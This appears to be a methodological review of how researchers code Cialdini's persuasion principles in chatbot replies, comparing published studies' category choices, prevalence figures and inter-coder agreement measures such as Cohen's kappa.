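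Some of the 21 matches are also strained. Guo and colleagues put cherry-picking, the selection of favourable data, under commitment and consistency, arguing that it exploits the audience's wish to stay consistent with prior beliefs. But selected data can also mislead readers who have no prior beliefs and haven't said or done anything they need to stay consistent with. Cherry-picking appears in 20.4% of the claims, which accounts for most of commitment's 26.6%. If the team had filed it under manipulated information, commitment would have dropped to between 6% and 8%. They also put ridicule under liking, because it transfers dislike of a person onto a claim.

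Almost any appeal will fit a principle if the coder stretches the principle far enough. Fear of losing muscle could be coded as scarcity, and guilt about the children as commitment to being a good father. The claim that the principles cover everything would then be safe from counterexamples, but we could learn little from a count of "commitment" about how often chatbots appeal to commitment.

### Why reciprocity went missing

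Guo and colleagues found six of the seven principles in their claims, but not reciprocity. They suggest this is probably because reciprocity unfolds over an exchange between people, and their data consisted of single claims. This fits the earlier point that a coder needs to see both the favour and the request.

A favour and a request can share one message, so there may be a further reason why reciprocity did not survive as a code. Fact-checked claims usually state something for people to believe, and few of these claims asked for anything. The strategy "call to action" appears in only 0.5% of them. Without a request, the reader has no way to repay a favour. The other six codes survived because the team applied them to statements, which an authority or a majority can still make sound true. If this is right, coders should find more reciprocity in chatbot conversations that lead up to a sale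 or a donation than in ones where the chatbot only argues for a view.

### A message that only gives evidence

Suppose a visitor tells the gym's chatbot that he comes to two classes a week, and it replies: "That's eight classes in four weeks, or £96. The monthly pass is £35. Shall I switch you over?" The chatbot gives a good reason for its request. It doesn't cite an expert, set a deadline, compliment him or mention other members, and its reply is coded 0 on all seven principles.

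Seven zeros is the right coding under Cialdini's theory, because a visitor who checks the sum isn't taking a shortcut. But "We open at six" also gets seven zeros, so the data don't distinguish a persuasive argument from a message that persuades nobody. If a researcher then reports that 40% of a chatbot's messages use a principle, readers may assume that the other 60% were neutral.

Coders may also be tempted to fit the argument into one of the seven codes, usually authority if the message mentions a source. The misinformation scheme would be worse for coding it. Its closest strategy is "specificity", giving details to create an impression of thorough research, which is grouped under manipulated information. That grouping makes sense for a collection in which fact-checkers rated 76% of the claims false and 4% true, but a coder who used it on the gym's chatbot might mark correct arithmetic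 as manipulation.

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses word lists and simple rules to score English text on fifteen dimensions. Five of them concern reasoning: evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and acknowledgement of the opponent's view. Numbers and units raise the evidence score, so the message about the monthly pass would score on evidence. It would get the same score if the price were wrong, because the index doesn't check whether claims are true.

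Leaving out evidence matters when studying what persuades people. Gong and colleagues tested the index on four sets of arguments, each with a measure of persuasive success, such as which of two arguments people found more convincing. Evidence was clearly associated with success in two sets and more weakly in the others. A scheme limited to the seven principles can't detect that association.

The simplest fix is to add two codes, one for evidence or argument and one for any other tactic, such as fear or guilt. Zeros on all nine codes would then mean that the coder found no persuasion. The "other" code needs regular checking because it can fill up with very different tactics, but it at least shows how much the principles leave out.

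### Three pairs that are hard to separate

Even techniques that researchers know well often fit more than one code. In the "that's not all" technique, a seller improves an offer before the customer answers. It falls under consistency in SITT, but Gong and colleagues put it under reciprocity because the improvement makes the customer feel indebted. Three other overlaps are likely to come up constantly in chatbot conversations.

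**Authority and social proof.** "Most doctors recommend strength training" refers to both experts and a majority. Under the rule given earlier, social proof requires a message to report other people's choices, so advice from doctors counts only as authority. "Most doctors lift weights themselves" reports a choice by experts and gets both codes. This distinction is workable but a little artificial, since a reader told that most doctors agree may well be impressed by how many do.

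Other definitions separate social proof from authority differently. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues say social proof can include widely admired and well-known individuals, so an admired surgeon could count as either. The Persuasion Index has no dimension for social proof. It counts "most people" towards authority and "everyone" towards propaganda, so two gym messages that differ only in that phrase could look like different tactics.

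Liking and unity can both rest on something the speaker and the reader have in common. Under the rules given earlier, "I love running in the rain too" counts as liking (a shared taste) and "We Leeds runners look after our own" counts as unity (a shared group). "Fellow runner here!" could be either, because some people see running as just an activity and others see it as part of their identity. The coder would have to know which is true of the reader.

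Researchers who use six principles have no unity code, and *Mind What You Ask For* defines liking to include sympathy for people who share our beliefs or resemble us. Researchers using six codes will therefore label as liking some of what those using seven label as unity. SITT lists similarity as a technique under liking but puts the "We" rule under social norms. The Persuasion Index counts "we" and "us" as engagement, along with questions and the past tense.

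**Commitment and an ordinary reminder.** Chatbots often refer to what a user has said, and a good adviser does the same. Compare two messages to someone who has mentioned wanting to run 10 km by October:

- "You wanted to run 10 km by October, and the Tuesday class follows a 10 km plan. Shall I book it?"
- "You told me you'd run 10 km by October. Are you going to stick to that? Shall I book the Tuesday class?"

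Both messages cite the user's earlier words before making a request, so the rule given earlier would label both as commitment. But in the first, the user's goal explains why the class is suitable. One way to separate them is to rewrite each message without mentioning that the user said it. "If you'd like to run 10 km by October, the Tuesday class follows a 10 km plan" is still a good reason to book. Only the request remains of the second message, so it depended on the user's wish to be consistent.

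This test won't settle every case, because a user who has stopped caring about the 10 km may still feel held to it by the first message, and the text won't show that. But without some such test, a chatbot with a long memory will score high on commitment just for remembering what people want. The published schemes don't help much. SITT has a separate technique, under context, for telling people how close they are to a goal. The Persuasion Index uses "commitment" to mean the speaker's own resolve, as in "I already pledged to bike to work, so I support this proposal."

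### What each remedy loses

Researchers can deal with overlap by letting a message carry several codes, by setting an order of precedence, or by merging the codes that overlap. The choice can change which principle seems to dominate. Take 100 invented messages, of which 20 use authority alone, 30 use social proof alone, 40 use both and 10 use neither:

| Procedure | Authority | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
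| Multi-label coding | 60 | 70 |
| One code, authority takes precedence | 60 | 30 |
| One code, social proof takes precedence | 20 | 70 |
| One merged code | 90 (combined) | |

With an order of precedence, every message gets one code and the percentages add up to 100, but the researchers have partly decided the result in advance. In this example, authority is either twice as common as social proof or less than a third as common, depending on the order. A related approach is to code only the main cue. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) sorts prompts that people write to models by "primary social cue". This is fairer than a fixed order when one cue obviously dominates, but in "Most doctors lift weights themselves" neither authority nor social proof does, so the coder has to guess.

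Merging codes makes the coder's job easier but loses the distinction between them. The same paper groups its 13 strategies into four broader mechanisms, one of which combines reciprocity, rapport and shared identity. A reader given only that broad label couldn't tell whether a chatbot flatters its users or does them favours. Merging is still reasonable if coders can't apply the distinction. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, began with 45 strategies for donation conversations and cut them to 41 after trial labelling showed that several were hard to tell apart. Liking and unity might need to be merged in a chatbot study. Authority and social proof probably don't, since most messages will contain only one of them.

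Multi-label coding loses the least information, because a researcher who has recorded both codes can still apply an order of precedence or merge them later. Two of the studies that apply the six principles to text written by language models use this method: *Mind What You Ask For* and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). In the first, replies contained an average of 1.8 principles.

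Two codes may record the same cue. In an extreme case, the Persuasion Index counts the phrase "according to" towards evidence, authority and propaganda. If a chatbot often cites its sources this way, all three scores rise together, which does not show that the chatbot tends to combine three tactics.

A limit on the number of codes causes the opposite error. Guo and colleagues allowed at most five tactics per claim, so labeling some tactics could leave no room for others, which made tactics seem less likely to occur together. On average, two groups of strategies appeared together about a quarter less often than expected by chance. Against a baseline that kept the number of labels in each claim fixed, the shortfall was only about 7%, so most of it came from the counting procedure. A chatbot study with seven codes can easily avoid this problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each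 principle, as *Mind What You Ask For* did with its four judges.

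## Which principles do coders find in chatbots' answers?

Researchers usually find commitment, authority and social proof to be the most common of Cialdini's principles in text from language models. Scarcity and reciprocity tend to be rare, and the ranking of liking varies. The percentages differ widely between studies. Social proof appears in 59% of the answers in one sample and 32% in another, and commitment in 42% and 82%. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked the models to do and how they counted.

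### Models with orders to persuade

The larger hand-coded sample is the 517 emotional and rational answers in *Mind What You Ask For*. In their prompts, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also gave the gender of the person to be persuaded, the strength of a personality trait, and the person's opinion on the question. They counted a principle as present only if at least three of the four judges saw it, so a tie counted as absent.

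Social proof appeared in 59% of the answers, authority in 45.6%, commitment and consistency in 41.8%, liking in 27.1%, scarcity in 8.3% and reciprocity in 1.9%. Commitment, liking, social proof and scarcity were more common in answers to the emotional prompts than in answers to the rational ones. The rational answers relied mainly on authority and social proof, probably because models prompted to sound rational cite research and institutions. Reciprocity was too rare in either group to show a significant difference.

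The overall percentages are therefore averages over two instructions, and they depend on how many answers each instruction contributed. The team also wrote a neutral prompt that asked for arguments to change someone's mind, but the judges coded only the answers to the emotional and rational prompts. So the figures don't show which principles these models would use when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

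The figure for commitment is a little odd, because the person in the prompt already holds the opposite opinion and a wish to be consistent should make them harder to persuade. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that the models used the principle to reinforce the stability of a point of view, which is quite different from how commitment worked in Freedman and Fraser's road-sign study.

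The paper also compares individual models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo used only commitment in its emotional answers, and Claude 3 Opus used scarcity more than any other principle in its rational ones. But the 517 answers average only about 43 for each of the twelve models, or about twenty for each kind of prompt, so these profiles could easily change with another sample. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The study therefore provides better evidence that a prompt's wording changes the mix of principles than evidence about how any current chatbot behaves.

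*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) simulated a social network in which 18 to 42 language-model agents read one another's posts for ten rounds. One agent was told to persuade the others to support a policy, such as a ban on sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and in half the runs a second persuader argued against it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. No people took part, so the counts show how models argue with other models.

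Each persuader wrote a plan before it acted. GPT-5-mini labelled the plans and the messages separately for the same six principles, and only 72.7% of the labels on the plans also appeared on the messages. Social proof was in 84.8% of plans and 49.6% of messages. Commitment fell from 90.2% to 74.7%. Authority, liking and scarcity each fell by between 4 and 9 percentage points, while reciprocity rose slightly, from 14% to 16.5%. The researchers checked whether the persuaders had delivered the missing principles through likes, reposts or follows instead, and found that they hadn't.

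The researchers conclude that the plans overstate the rhetoric that readers see. Part of the gap may also come from the labelling. A plan to mention how many cities have already banned petrol cars is easy to recognise as social proof, but the finished post may give it only half a sentence, which a classifier could miss. Two annotators judged 87.3% of the labels on 50 messages correct, but they did not check the labels on the plans.

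Either way, counting tactics from a model's stated strategy, as Nozue and colleagues did with their donation agents, can misstate how often its messages use them. On these figures, social proof would appear in about 85% of messages if counted from the plans, but in half if counted from the messages themselves.

### Models that users ask for advice

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that hadn't been instructed to change users' minds, which is closer to how most people use them. A simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The study put this question to 20 models for all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions and non-religious outlooks, which gave 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 then rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages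 it).

The analysis of Cialdini's principles used only 28 of these answers, four for each rating. Six people also rated them and highlighted the passages that most influenced their scores. One of the paper's authors then looked for the principles in the highlighted passages. The answers came from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025.

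The coder found commitment and consistency in 23 of the 28 answers, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7, and did not find reciprocity, scarcity or unity in any. The appendix, which lists the codes for each answer, instead gives totals of 24 for commitment and consistency and 12 for social proof. One answer has a commitment code in the appendix but not in a shorter table in the main text, which would account for the first difference. The difference for social proof has no obvious explanation.

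These codes are looser than the rules given earlier for the gym's chatbot. Israelsen and colleagues counted "Struggling with faith is a common experience" as social proof, but doubt is a condition people don't choose, like back pain. They counted advice to speak with a priest or a scholar as authority, although the advice doesn't use the expert's opinion as a reason to agree. They counted suggestions to read a holy book or attend a few services as commitment, because small steps may increase a person's investment in the path. Under the earlier rule, a small step counts only as part of a sequence, which a single answer can't contain.

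The question itself also explains why consistency was so common. The user has just said what they have believed all their life, so almost any sensible answer will compare the old faith with the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro described a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as a harmonious evolution, which fits the principle well because it uses the user's past as a reason to go ahead. A plain list of differences between two religions is a more doubtful example of consistency.

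The sample was also more opinionated than the full set of answers. Israelsen and colleagues call ratings of 1, 2, 6 and 7 strong, and by design 16 of the 28 sampled answers had one of those ratings. In the full set, they describe Grok 4.20 as unusual because more than 20% of its answers were strong for every religion. The 28 answers can show which principles may occur in advice of this kind, but not how often a typical user would meet them.

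Israelsen and colleagues chose a subject on which an answer could sway someone, while Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied more ordinary questions in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts, from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, into opening questions. Language models played the users in 15 styles, such as argumentative or venting, and five models replied: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. Half of the 6,000 conversations included an instruction to be persuasive.

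An LLM annotator labelled the replies with 40 persuasion techniques. In the conversations with no instruction to persuade, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common were logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, and framing, in 34.3%. Neither is one of Cialdini's seven principles, so a coder using only those would have missed much of what the annotator found.

The scheme does include a code called reciprocity, which was more common in replies to users who expressed negative emotions. The code probably means matching the other speaker rather than returning a favour, because the 40 techniques come from the same taxonomy as the list used by Wei and colleagues, where reciprocity has that meaning. That would fit the finding, since a chatbot replying to a sad user may well match them.

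### Why the percentages don't compare

Commitment appeared in 42% of the hand-coded sample from 2025 and 82% of the one from 2026. The models changed in that time, but so did nearly everything else, so the two figures don't show that chatbots doubled their use of commitment.

The most obvious difference between the two samples is the prompt. In the first, the model had to attack an opinion, and in the second, it had to respond to a plan that the user already favoured. The presence of an opponent can also matter. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, commitment's share of GPT-4o's labels was 9.5 percentage points higher when a second persuader argued the other side, and liking's share was lower.

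Topic can matter even more. In the same study, the GPT persuaders used authority in 81% of their messages about technology and AI policy but in only 7% of those about cultural and social norms, where they used liking (95%) and commitment (86%) instead. The Gemini models showed the same pattern more weakly, with authority ranging from 15% to 63%. If a researcher drew nine messages in ten from technology policy and the rest from social norms, authority would appear in about 74% of the sample. With the proportions reversed, it would appear in about 14%, even though the persuader used authority at the same rate on each topic. Poungpeth and colleagues found a similar effect in chatbots that had not been told to persuade. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall.

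The studies also coded different units of text. The four judges in *Mind What You Ask For* read whole answers, which often contained several arguments and so could use several principles. The coder in the faith study worked from passages that raters had highlighted, so a compliment that no rater highlighted was not counted. The network study labelled posts and replies.

With multi-label coding, a principle's percentage can be the share of answers that contain it or its share of all labels. The shares of answers add up to more than 100%. The table shows both for the two hand-coded samples, with the shares of labels calculated from the published figures.

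| Principle | Persuasive answers, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues: share of answers | The same: share of labels | Advice on religion, Israelsen and colleagues: share of answers | The same: share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 23% | 82% | 41% |
| Authority | 45.6% | 25% | 61% | 30% |
| Social proof | 59% | 32% | 32% | 16% |
| Liking | 27.1% | 15% | 25% | 13% |
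| Scarcity | 8.3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Unity | not coded | not coded | 0% | 0% |

Social proof accounts for 32% of labels in the first paper and appears in 32% of answers in the second. Because the denominators differ, the matching figures don't show that the two samples agree. Social proof was almost twice as common in the first.

The network study reports some figures as shares of messages, such as its 74.7% for commitment, and others as shares of labels, such as its 35.5% for GPT-4o's commitment in the runs with two persuaders. It also describes the GPT models' leading pair of principles as commitment and social proof in one place and as commitment and liking in another. For GPT-4o against an opponent, authority ranks second in the printed shares, at 23.4%. The top pair evidently depends on the model and the setting.

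Small samples cause trouble mainly with the rare principles. If scarcity really occurred in 8.3% of answers, a random draw of 28 would contain none about one time in eleven. If reciprocity occurred in 1.9%, more than half of such draws would contain none. The faith study's zeros are therefore no evidence that newer models have dropped these principles. (Its 28 answers weren't a random draw either, which makes the comparison weaker still.)

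Reciprocity should also be rarer in single answers than in exchanges, for the reason given earlier. The network study had more back-and-forth, with persuaders often replying directly to other agents, and its figure of 16.5% is higher, as expected, though the difference deserves little weight. The classifier's reciprocity labels were also among its less reliable ones. Annotators judged 83% of them correct.

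### What a high count leaves open

A high count of persuasion techniques doesn't show that a chatbot manipulates people. In Poungpeth and colleagues' study, 99.96% of the chatbots' replies contained at least one technique, so the label can't separate the bad replies from the good ones. The annotator also found a technique in 63.4% of the 372 comments that people had written under the original Reddit posts, and few readers would call most of those commenters manipulators. People used some of the harsher tactics more often than the models did, even though fewer of their comments contained any technique. They were more likely to use negative emotion, and they sometimes used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies.

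Poungpeth and colleagues open their paper with an invented reply to a depressed student, which tells him that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. They call this social proof. The statistic may make him more willing to follow the advice to look for help at his university, but it is also a fairly kind thing to tell someone who feels alone. A tally of social proof would count this reply the same as one in which a chatbot invents satisfied customers.

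Counts also don't show whether a principle was used to encourage or discourage a choice. In the appendix to the faith study, authority appears in 10 of the 12 answers that GPT 5.4 rated as discouraging the change of religion (1 to 3), but in only 5 of the 12 that it rated as encouraging it (5 to 7). Much of the authority in this sample therefore appears in warnings, including some about a religious group's documented problems. In several of the coded passages, the chatbot also tells the user to take their time, which is roughly the opposite of pressing for a quick decision. Warnings can manipulate people too, but the total of 17 doesn't show whether these did.

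Israelsen and colleagues argue that these patterns strongly suggest that models' answers may be affecting people's decisions. They add that the size of any effect is unknown and that further work should measure how users respond. The second statement is safer, because the user in their study was a fixed prompt with no decision to make.

The network study did measure its audience, though that audience consisted of models. By the second or third round, 94% of the other agents' messages shared a principle with an earlier persuader message. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because most persuader messages carried the commitment label and half carried social proof, so a reply with any common label would nearly always match one of them by chance. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages openly reversed a position, but a separate measure of the agents' beliefs showed far more change. The wording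 of the messages could therefore both overstate and understate influence.

The faith study's best evidence of unfair treatment comes from swapping the two religions in the question and comparing the answers, not from Cialdini's codes. Every model favoured some directions of conversion over others. Across the 20 models, the odds of encouraging someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds of encouraging someone to join were 67% lower. Israelsen and colleagues note that such differences need not be bias, since religions differ in what they demand of members and in whether they accept converts.

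The same swap could make the principle counts more useful. If a chatbot told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism to consult a priest first, a researcher could check whether it also told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism to consult a Buddhist teacher. Even if every answer appealed to authority, so that the counts showed no difference, the choice of authority could still favour one side.

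## How far do coders agree?

One of the faith study's authors coded its 28 answers alone and found authority in 17 of them, so it is unknown whether a second coder would have agreed. The usual check is blind double coding, in which two people label the same texts without seeing each other's labels.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts that both coders labelled the same way, but it is misleadingly high when a code is rare. If one message in a hundred appeals to scarcity, two coders who never mark scarcity will agree on every message.

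### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two coders reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance, if each had marked the same number of messages but picked them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 200 messages from the gym's chatbot. Each marks scarcity in 10, but only 4 messages are in both sets.

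| | Second coder: scarcity | Second coder: no scarcity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: scarcity | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First coder: no scarcity | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The coders agree on 188 messages, or 94%. Two coders who each marked 5% of the messages at random would both mark a given message 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both leave it unmarked 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

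The low figure is the fairer one. Between them, the coders marked 16 messages as scarcity, and they agreed on a quarter of those.

Kappa is also more sensitive to a single message when a code is rare. One more shared message would raise the coders' kappa to 0.47, and one fewer would lower it to 0.26. If each coder had instead marked 100 messages and 94 of them were the same, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88, and one more shared message would raise it only to 0.90.

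Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the cut-offs arbitrary, and the scale does not adjust for how rare a code is.

### Hostage negotiations

Gilbert's (2010) master's thesis, *Persuasion detection in conversation*, used Cialdini's principles to label 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations. According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki for academic papers, three annotators tagged the transcripts in two rounds. In the first round, they used the principles plus a code called "reason", and if an utterance contained several kinds of persuasion, they ranked them by importance. Kappa averaged about 0.41 in transcripts of more than 200 utterances.

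The annotators dropped the code "reason" because they found it hard to apply. They also improved the definitions and examples, added an "other" code for persuasion outside Cialdini's list, and took more care to tag the hostage-takers' own attempts at persuasion. Average agreement in the second round was 0.78.

This is good evidence that revising a codebook helps, but some of the gain came from removing the hardest code, the one for reasons. Coders need that code for the gym's message that eight classes cost £96 and a monthly pass £35. Adding an evidence code, as suggested earlier, will probably lower agreement. The annotators also seem to have tagged the same transcripts twice, so familiarity may have helped them.

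It is also hard to judge agreement on any single principle from an average kappa. The published version of the corpus has 18,847 utterances, of which fewer than 12% are persuasive, according to AcaWiki's *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*. The researchers had chosen negotiations because Twitter, text messages and chat rooms contained too few direct attempts to persuade. The published scheme has eight labels because it counts commitment and consistency separately and includes "other". At the corpus's rate, a transcript of 200 utterances would contain at most about 24 persuasive ones, an average of three per label.

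Coders can reach high agreement by leaving out doubtful cases. AcaWiki's *Believe me—We can do this!* describes a 2011 project in which eight trained annotators marked persuasion tactics in blog posts with a kappa above 0.8. Their guidelines concentrated on "blatant persuasion", where the author's intent is clear. The intent behind a chatbot's reply to someone asking for advice is rarely that clear.

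### The Lumen codebook

In *Lumen*, Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) built a program that flags influence cues in text. To train it, they needed about 3,000 labelled texts, including phishing emails, news articles and Facebook ads that a Russian propaganda agency had aimed at Americans. Nine undergraduates labelled the texts. They trained on the codebook, tried it on 20 texts and then on 40, and discussed the problems after each trial. They then co-coded 260 texts to measure agreement and divided up the rest, so most texts in the dataset were each labelled by only one student.

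Kappa on the 260 texts ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 and raw agreement from 66% to 99%. Shi and colleagues publish only the ranges, so a reader can't tell whether agreement on authority was high or low. Reciprocity occurs in 5% of the whole dataset, which would be about 13 of the 260 texts, so its kappa would have been unstable.

They prefer another measure, Perreault and Leigh's index, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. They argue that traditional measures don't count it as agreement when both coders mark a code absent. But kappa counts those cases (184 of them in the scarcity example) and then subtracts the number expected by chance. Perreault and Leigh's index assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no code is always 50%, however rare the code is, and takes a square root at the end. For the scarcity example it gives 0.94, the same as raw agreement to two decimals, although both coders marked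 only a quarter of the messages that either had marked.

Kappa also has the weakness that its value depends on how common a code is, so it is hard to compare across sets of texts. The Lumen coders found scarcity in 65% of phishing emails and 3% of fake news articles. Suppose those shares are right, and that each coder spots scarcity in 80% of the texts that contain it and wrongly marks it in 3% of the others. Two such coders would agree on 77% of the phishing emails, with a kappa of 0.54, and on 93% of the fake news, with a kappa of 0.34. Kappa is higher for the phishing emails and raw agreement is higher for the fake news, although the coders are equally accurate on both.

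Some of the disagreement probably came from the codebook. Shi and colleagues added three subcodes because the texts often called for them. Indignation and call to action went under commitment, and admonition (warning, scolding or reminding people of a duty) went under social proof. Admonition and social proof have the same two examples, so a coder who relied on the examples couldn't tell the two codes apart. One of the examples, "More riots are coming this summer", also doesn't seem to fit social proof, since the reader isn't meant to join in.

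Call to action is also broad, because it covers any instruction, such as "click here". On the gym's website, that would put almost every request under commitment, whether or not the user had committed to anything. The authority code includes the phrase "According to data from Mapping Police Violence", which the codebook also lists as an example of objective writing. If naming a source is enough, that would help explain why the coders found authority in 71% of the texts.

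### Which principles fail

Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, published a separate kappa for each code. Two of the researchers, both with training in digital forensics, independently labelled 228 reports by fraud victims. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the same reports. Six of their codes correspond at least roughly to Cialdini's principles:

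| Code | What the coder had to decide | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Did the fraudster claim to represent a government, the police or a company? | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | Did the demands escalate, for example with new fees after a payment? | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Social proof | Did the fraudster point to other people's success? | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Urgency (scarcity) | Did the fraudster set a deadline or claim limited availability? | 0.65 | 0.59 |
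| Reciprocity | Did the fraudster give something first, to create an obligation? | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Liking | Did the fraudster build rapport through romance, flattery or emotional connection? | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Coders agreed least on reciprocity and liking. The authority question concerns something that either happened or didn't, such as a caller claiming to be from the bank. The reciprocity question requires judging the giver's purpose, and the liking question is a matter of degree, since nearly every fraudster is friendly at some point.

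Wen and colleagues point instead to the rarity of the two codes, each of which had fewer than 30 positive cases. Kappa is unstable at such numbers. If each coder marked 25 of the 228 reports as liking, for instance, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that they had 13 or 14 of them in common. They would have agreed on about 90% of all reports but on only slightly more than half of those each had marked. The data can't separate the two explanations, and both probably apply to chatbots.

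Coders agreed well on consistency, but the code records only demands for more money. This narrow definition suits fraud and makes agreement easier, but it covers less of the principle. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether coders could agree on a message like "You told me you'd run 10 km by October".

The coders also read victims' recollections rather than the fraudsters' messages. Only 14.9% of reports about cryptocurrency investment fraud received the social proof code, although these frauds routinely show victims other people's supposed earnings. Only 4.9% of reports about romance scams received the liking code. When a victim didn't mention a tactic, both coders correctly recorded nothing, so they agreed closely on a code that missed most of what it was meant to measure. Researchers with full chatbot transcripts have less of this problem because they can read every message.

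### When the coder is a language model

Wen and colleagues found that the model agreed with the human coders (average kappa 0.69) as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.68). This is a reasonable case for using the model to code the other 10,766 reports, but the averages include five codes that aren't on Cialdini's list, and the model's kappa for reciprocity was much lower, at 0.42.

For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two researchers labelled the persuasion strategies in 100 items and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1 reached 0.57 with one researcher and 0.735 with the other. Another model, GLM-5.2, relabelled the full collection, and its kappa with GPT-5.1 was 0.817.

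The two models agreed with each other more than the two people did. The models may have applied the definitions more strictly, or they may have learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. Kappa counts shared mistakes as agreement, just as it does shared correct answers. Models don't always agree this well. Petrova and colleagues found kappas from 0.38 to 0.54 with three models and 41 strategies.

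The figures in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* are also micro-averaged, which usually means that the researchers pooled the yes-or-no decisions on every code before calculating one kappa. Pooling can make agreement look better than it is on any single code. If two coders guess, each marking social proof in a random 60% of messages and reciprocity in a random 5%, kappa is zero for both codes. But kappa for the pooled decisions is about 0.34, because both coders mark social proof far more often than reciprocity.

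*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports higher agreement on comments that covert chatbots posted in a field experiment, since discontinued. Two human raters labelled the cognitive biases that the comments exploited and reached a kappa of 0.835. Llama 3.3 reached 0.895 with one rater and 0.920 with the other. The researchers had used the same comments to revise their definitions, so they describe the model's accuracy as an upper bound on its accuracy with new comments. The same caution applies to any codebook tested on the texts used to revise it.

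A model's labels can also vary between runs. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model, run twice on the same input, gave identical labels 97% of the time. At that rate, about six of 200 messages would get a different label on the second run. That matters little if 100 of them contain the code, but a lot if only 10 do.

*A Computational Study of Persuasion in Dialogue* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses language models to label several collections of two-person dialogues with principles inspired by Cialdini, and examines how reliable and consistent the labels are. The mix of principles differed depending on whether participants were told to persuade, compromise or simply talk.

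Consistent labeling isn't enough for a comparison like that. Suppose a model always labels ordinary courtesy as liking. If people are more courteous when they compromise, the results will show a difference in liking that comes from the model's error. Researchers would need to check the model against human coders separately for each kind of dialogue.

### Checks that are weaker than they look

Blind double coding is slow, so researchers often show a person a finished label and ask whether it is right. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports that 87.3% of its labels were correct. Its annotators saw a badge reading "present" or "absent" next to each principle's definition and judged whether the badge was right. Petrova and colleagues had an expert review 100 labels in this way, and the expert confirmed 84. They call this verification, not independent annotation, and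 give no kappa for it.

A reviewer can accept a label she would never have chosen herself. When the definitions are loose, several labels are defensible for the same sentence. Bob's white-water rafting, for example, could be coded as either reciprocity or scarcity, and a reviewer shown either label may well approve it.

Rare codes can also get high approval easily, because most of their labels are "absent". The network study's classifier labeled 16.5% of messages as using reciprocity, and annotators judged about 83% of its reciprocity labels correct. If 16.5% is roughly the true rate, a classifier that labeled every message "absent" would be right about as often.

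In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an automated scorer looked for persuasion in transcripts of AI agents interacting, and paid annotators judged 76% of its findings correct. Two annotators reviewed some of the findings, and on 208 of these they gave the same verdict 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19. Two people who each approved 80% of the findings at random would agree 68% of the time. The annotators apparently tended to approve findings and rarely rejected the same ones, so their approval may be weak evidence that the scorer was right.

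The researchers traced some of the remaining disagreement to the examples in the instructions, which for three persuasion techniques were somewhat broader than the definitions. The scorer tended to follow the examples, while the human annotators, who saw both, tended to follow the definitions. A codebook like Lumen's, whose examples depart from its definitions, could therefore produce different results from a model than from students.

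Requiring a majority of judges can hide disagreement as well. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues counted a principle only when at least three of their four judges saw it, and in the main text they report no agreement coefficient for the 517 answers. If each judge independently spots a certain cue 30% of the time, the study will record it in about 8% of the cases where it occurs. If each judge spots it 70% of the time, the study will record it in about 65% of them.

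| Each judge marks the cue | At least three of four mark it |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.4% |
| 30% of the time | 8% |
| 50% of the time | 31% |
| 70% of the time | 65% |

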